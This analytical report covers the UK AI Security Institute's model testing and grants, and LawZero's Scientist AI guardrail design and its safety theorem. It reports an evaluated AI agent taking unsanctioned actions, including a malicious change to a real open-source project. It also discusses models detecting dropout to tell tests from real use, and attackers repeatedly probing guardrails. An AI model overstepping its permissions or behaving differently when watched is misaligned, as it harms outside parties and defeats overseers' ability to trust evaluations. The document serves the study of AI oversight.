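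AISI has also measured how long defenders have before the cyber abilities of closed models become freely available. In 2026 it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### When the test itself does damage

Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities can harm outsiders. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, an AI agent submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI ended all its evaluation runs within an hour of the alert and reviewed 122 of them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs (about 8%). In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

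AISI deserves credit for publishing the details, but the incident weakens the claim that public testers are automatically safe. It also matters to organisations that copy AISI's methods, because in June 2026 AISI had published an Engineering Playbook, a guide to its evaluation infrastructure that covers how to isolate agents. Anyone who built a testing system from that edition should check whether the later security changes apply to it.

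### Did developers change anything?

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before AI systems were widely used. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies decide how to deploy them. In March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

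AISI has probably led developers to fix some flaws. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on their models' security, and a company that invites testers in has little reason to ignore a working attack they hand over. But the government's press release is weak evidence of this, because the government is praising its own institute and names no flaw that was fixed. The 40-fold improvement doesn't show that AISI was responsible, because companies also employ their own testers and had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Developers' own accounts of what AISI reported and what they then changed would be better evidence, especially if they said whether their own staff had already found the problem.

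There is less reason to think that AISI has changed the timing of a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results, so the published report can't have influenced the launch. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, however.

### Access by permission

AISI tests closed models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it has no legal right to see them. In September 2026 it briefly lost access to some models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI its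 Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying only certain American organisations had access.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied that the institute could still test the models that represent the industry's main jumps in capability, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that full access returned after 17 days. That is quick for a dispute between governments, but 17 days could be the whole period between a model's completion and its launch.

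In October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI a right to test. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't easily force an American company to defy the US government. AISI's other work depends less on others' cooperation. Nobody can withdraw the copies of Inspect that people already have, and AISI can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without the developer's permission.

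Pre-release testing also misses how companies use their models internally. AISI's directors raised this with the prime minister on 30 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Inc. Russia's summary, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models in their own laboratories for months before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders often can't check whether a company is keeping to its own safety limits. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring and transparency, but these will be voluntary too.

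### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it in July 2025 with over £15 million in funding. The first partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and ARIA, which was already running Safeguarded AI. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and the Australian government also joined.

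AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the grant programme's advisory board, but separate expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

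Two other projects show the range of the research. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. They ask, for example, whether a system that deliberately forgets some information would be easier to control, an option that designers of human institutions don't have. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. If the new method works, developers might be able to steer training towards safer models. The team will also test whether a related change to the network speeds up training and improves performance, so this safety grant could help developers build more capable models too.

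It is too early to judge the research. The first teams received their awards only in February 2026, and AISI's list of posts from the following months includes none on their results, though grantees may have published papers independently. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

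### Are the grants too small?

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, enough for about four and a half researcher-years at an assumed full cost of £100,000 each. This amount is adequate for a mathematical project but tight for experiments on large models. Amazon's computing credits, worth up to £5 million, would add about £83,000 per project if AISI divided them equally. At $2 per chip-hour and $1.30 to the pound, that would buy about 54,000 chip-hours, a little over 1% of those used to pre-train the large Apertus model.

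The reply is that alignment research started from a low base and much of it doesn't require a frontier training run. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* judged even the original fund a meaningful addition to the field. Spreading the money over 60 projects also makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, provided someone can pay for larger tests of the successful ones. AISI says its partners may consider bigger grants in future.

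The companies' contributions are harder to assess, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have spent as much on outside alignment research anyway. The Alignment Project also makes AISI a partner of companies whose models it tests. An evaluator that depends on them for both access and research funding has reasons to avoid a public dispute, even if its staff are scrupulous.

### What AISI leaves out

The government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". It now emphasises threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, so a hospital can't rely on it to check whether a diagnostic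 model makes more mistakes with some groups of patients.

AISI's research has stayed broader than its name suggests. Since the name change, it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter users, and whether they admit to being AI when asked. Anyone can also use Inspect to write a test for bias, although a hospital would still need suitable patient data and someone who can interpret the results.

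Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to expand in a different direction, by helping British testing firms meet the standards that buyers of AI for critical infrastructure need. A national accreditation body could then certify those firms. The firms could bring AISI's methods to hospitals and power companies, which AISI doesn't have the staff to serve one by one. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical experts and say it should not become a research funder. The Alignment Project already draws on those experts, because AISI offers the project's grantees scientific guidance as well as money. ARIA or a research council could take over administering future grants, while AISI's scientists help choose the problems.

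## LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that received one of the Alignment Project's grants, hopes to build a new kind of AI, called Scientist AI, that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. It hopes the same design can also serve as a guardrail, a separate system that checks an existing AI's answers or proposed actions and can block them.

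Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025. He also contributed to Abecassis and colleagues' plan for a middle-power laboratory and to the guaranteed-safe AI research behind ARIA's gatekeepers.

### Money and staff

LawZero started with 15 staff and about $30 million in donations, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The donors included Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. LawZero (2025) announced in August that a grant from the Gates Foundation had raised the total to more than $35 million.

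By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero hoped to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI, but didn't say how much.

In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Canada had also signed a letter of intent to back the organisation (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). On 16 September the two governments promised up to C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada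 (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or a little over C$160 million, from Germany.

BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the C$300 million as secured, but LawZero's announcement says "up to", so the final amount may be smaller. At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the full sum is worth roughly US$215 million, six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, but its independence from governments will now depend on the terms of the funding.

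### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that pre-training on human text and the rewards used in post-training can both give a model goals that nobody chose. The model may copy human drives such as self-preservation from the text, or learn from the rewards to flatter its users. Their proposed alternative has four parts.

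1. Software labels the training data. It records direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim by somebody, with the source and date. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the system learns that the website said so.

2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions once all the data have been taken into account. The starting assumptions favour simple explanations of how the world works.

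3. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for what the data show. If an author wrote that a drug works, one of the proposals has to be that the drug really does work. The Predictor judges how likely each proposal is, and can average over several sets of them before it answers.

4. Ordinary software decides what to do with the Predictor's estimates. It can release an answer, withhold it or block another AI's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

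An invented example shows why the labels in the first step matter. Suppose 20% of new drugs work, and manufacturers praise 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. When a manufacturer praises its drug, the probability that the drug works is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The manufacturer's praise is therefore weak evidence. If an independent trial then reports success, and such trials report success for 90% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones, the probability that the drug is good rises to about 77%. A model trained only to imitate manufacturers would learn to praise the drug, whereas the Predictor should learn how strong the praise is as evidence.

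### Training without rewards for results

The most important rule is about how the developer trains the Predictor. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because customers read the forecast and withdrew their money. If the developer rewarded the Predictor for being right, training would favour forecasts that make themselves come true.

Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback, and call the resulting property consequence invariance. The data stay fixed during a training run, and the developer may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used them. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and later outcomes can enter the data for a future run as ordinary observations.

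The rule would be hard for a business to follow. A company that dropped a version of its model because customers disliked the answers would be selecting for answers that please customers, even if it never used their complaints in training.

### How the guardrail decides

In the simplest version, the guardrail blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. The version in the paper compares the risk of acting, p₁, with the risk of doing nothing, p₀:

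rise = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If an action would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the rise is about 2.3 on a natural-log scale, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action. An increase from one in ten million to one in a million also gives 2.3, so this guardrail might block actions whose added risk hardly matters. Designers can limit the problem by treating all probabilities below a chosen floor as equal.

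The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. That assumption is reasonable when an agent is about to delete files, but a hospital system that withholds an urgent drug order may harm the patient. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### The main theorem

The paper's central result concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" has a specific meaning here. The designers choose a serious harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how much the system may add to its likelihood. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed that limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that at every point in training:

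probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's values are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.

The proof is short:

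1. Before training, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most R.

2. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C, so afterwards it is at most C × R.

3. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average of the fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each.

4. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the overall probability is also at most C × R.

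If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the theorem would only cap the chance at 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for identifying what LawZero has to show.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

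The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To let the chatbot harm 100 people, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

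The paper presents that figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats errors on different messages as independent, which they are unlikely to be. A Predictor that can't recognise slow manipulation would misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some band had this blind spot, R would be about one in 1,000 or higher. According to the paper's appendix, the argument weakens if harmful mistakes lie in directions that barely affect the loss. A blind spot about rare events would probably be a mistake of this kind.

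The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This argument is more convincing, since the lack of such a signal removes one known way for models to learn manipulation. But training may still favour dangerous Predictors strongly by accident, and a rare type of Predictor could become common if it happened to be easy to train.

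### What remains untested

The table lists the main assumptions behind the safety case. Bengio and colleagues argue for these assumptions but report no experiments testing any of them.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar loss | One blind spot causes thousands of mistakes |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Something that training favours happens to go with danger |
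| Training ignores the consequences of answers | Customer reactions influence which version survives |
| Even an ideal Predictor's guardrail would be good enough | Many small permitted risks add up, or the data contain no sign of a hazard |
| The Predictor understands statements as people mean them | It learns what people usually say instead of what is true |

The software that would label the data in the first step is also missing. The paper describes what the software must do but gives no finished algorithm.

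Researchers could test some of the assumptions experimentally. They could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Researchers could also test a Predictor's understanding by asking it about the same claim in two forms, "X is true" and "an expert said X", and checking whether the answers differ when they should.

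The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on C or R, so it holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal one, so it becomes safe if the ideal Predictor is. But this result gives no assurance about a model trained with limited computing power.

LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claims that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off, which is more than the theorem shows. It does make clear that the case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on the Predictor. The exclusion of agents matters because LawZero wants its first product to be a guardrail for other companies' models, many of which act as agents.

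### An experiment on existing models

LawZero researchers have published an experiment on a related problem, which LawZero's *Research* summarizes. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model read several sentences, the researchers disturbed its internal signals at one of them, either by switching some signals off (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed.

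All the models could easily detect the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish dropout from noise after seeing examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and it did better when the disturbance was stronger.

Developers have used dropout during training, so a model that detects it could distinguish training from real use and behave differently in each. This somewhat supports LawZero's view that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about an ordinary model. The experiment provides no evidence that Scientist AI would be more honest, because it involved neither the Predictor nor the guardrail.

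### One million actions

To judge the guardrail, a buyer would need to know both how many harmful actions it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake, because harmful actions are likely to be rare.

Suppose a company's AI agents propose one million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it blocks 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. An employee who spent two minutes on each blocked action would need about 336 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, to review them all. Because fewer than one in 100 of the blocked actions would be harmful, the employee might start approving everything.

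The company could raise the threshold, or send everything the guardrail flags to a slower second check. The table compares these options, again with invented rates. The higher threshold catches 80% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The second check confirms 95% of the harmful actions it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
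|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Original plus second check | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

Scientist AI could in principle provide both checks, because the Predictor can answer quickly by itself or more slowly with the Explainer's help. But both checks use the same network, so they would probably tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller than in the table.

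False alarms are especially disruptive in long tasks because they compound, as an agent's own errors do. If each action has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 39% of harmless 50-action jobs will be blocked at least once.

A guardrail can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistaken. If each harmful action costs $10,000 and each mistaken block costs $10, the original guardrail prevents $950,000 of damage at a cost of about $100,000. If a mistaken block costs $100, the cost rises to about $1 million and the company would do better without the guardrail. Honest probabilities would help because a bank and a marketing agency could each set a threshold that matches its own costs.

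The example also assumes that nobody is trying to get past the guardrail. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The safety theorem does not cover deliberate attacks on the Predictor, although Bengio and colleagues expect the data labels to give some protection. For example, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page would reach the Predictor labeled as text from that page, with no authority as a command.

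### Turning a predictor into an agent

A good predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, and repeat. The user would supply the goal, so the program would not need any goals hidden in the neural network.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any goals to be written in ordinary code that people can read and audit, with the guardrail checking each action. This is an improvement if the main danger is that a model secretly pursues goals of its own. It does little against a person who wants to cause harm and writes the program without the guardrail. An accurate Predictor might help that person more than a chatbot trained to refuse would. LawZero will therefore have to control access to a capable Predictor about as carefully as companies do with their frontier models,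 which would be difficult if it published the weights.

LawZero is itself working on agents that use the Predictor. Its long-term case will depend on whether it can make those agents safe, which the July theorem doesn't cover.

### Whether anyone can train it

The Predictor has to estimate things that never appear directly in the training data, such as whether an agent is trying to deceive its user. Researchers often can't check estimates of someone's intentions, so the Predictor might give plausible answers that don't reflect the information the network relies on internally. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

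Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must put its reasons into words, and that training penalises reasons that don't fit together. They expect the Predictor to learn about real facts because one fact can explain many people's statements. A bridge collapse, for example, explains hundreds of news reports, photographs and complaints from drivers. They concede that the network could still contain beliefs it can't express in words.

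The bridge example is persuasive for events that leave many independent traces. It is less persuasive for a deceptive agent's plan, where a guardrail would be most valuable, because such a plan may leave few traces or none.

LawZero could begin more cheaply by using existing open-source models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio planned at the launch to demonstrate the method with them. The paper specifies that the full Predictor should not start from an existing language model, but allows experiments that do. Such experiments could show whether the method makes a model more honest, but not that the Predictor is free of human drives, since the starting model would already have learned from imitation.

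### The cost of a guardrail as clever as the agent

According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail has to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If he is right, LawZero has to keep pace with frontier AI developers even if it supplies only a safety component.

The new government money is small by that standard. If LawZero spent half of the C$300 million on chip time, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for Apertus, it could run about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 12 times what Apertus needed and four times the estimate for GPT-4, but less than a sixth of the estimate for Grok 4. LawZero would also need some of that computing for experiments and failed runs.

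Running the guardrail would also add to the customer's computing bill, and could roughly double it if the guardrail were as large as the agent and read everything the agent did. Averaging over ten sets of explanations for each decision might cost several times more.

Bengio said LawZero's first aim was to demonstrate the method, so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a frontier-scale model with it and LawZero wouldn't have to. The C$300 million came after a theoretical paper and before a product, which suggests that this approach can raise money. But any advantage the method shows in a small model may shrink in a larger one, as it may for the teams in SPRIND's competition.

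Bengio's requirement may also be too strict for some uses. A weaker model can probably recognise that an agent is about to delete a database or email patient records to a stranger. It is more likely to miss a plan in which every step looks harmless. ARIA's gatekeeper could use a small checker because the AI had to supply a proof with each design. LawZero's guardrail receives no such proof, so it has to predict the consequences itself.

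### Will anybody buy it?

Companies are investing heavily in agents because customers want systems that do things for them. A system that only answers questions might lose to those products even if it were safer.

The paper replies that a Predictor can still search databases, run simulations and use other tools if separate software makes the requests. A guardrail also avoids most of this competition, because every company that sells agents could be a customer. Patriquin reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and may later offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. The guardrail is the more realistic plan, but it would have to work better than whatever monitoring the agents' developers provide, and customers would have to accept the delays and mistaken blocks it causes.

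Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is a reasonable attitude for a charity, but much of Canada's and Germany's money would then have gone toward something companies were going to provide anyway, unless those companies had used LawZero's research.
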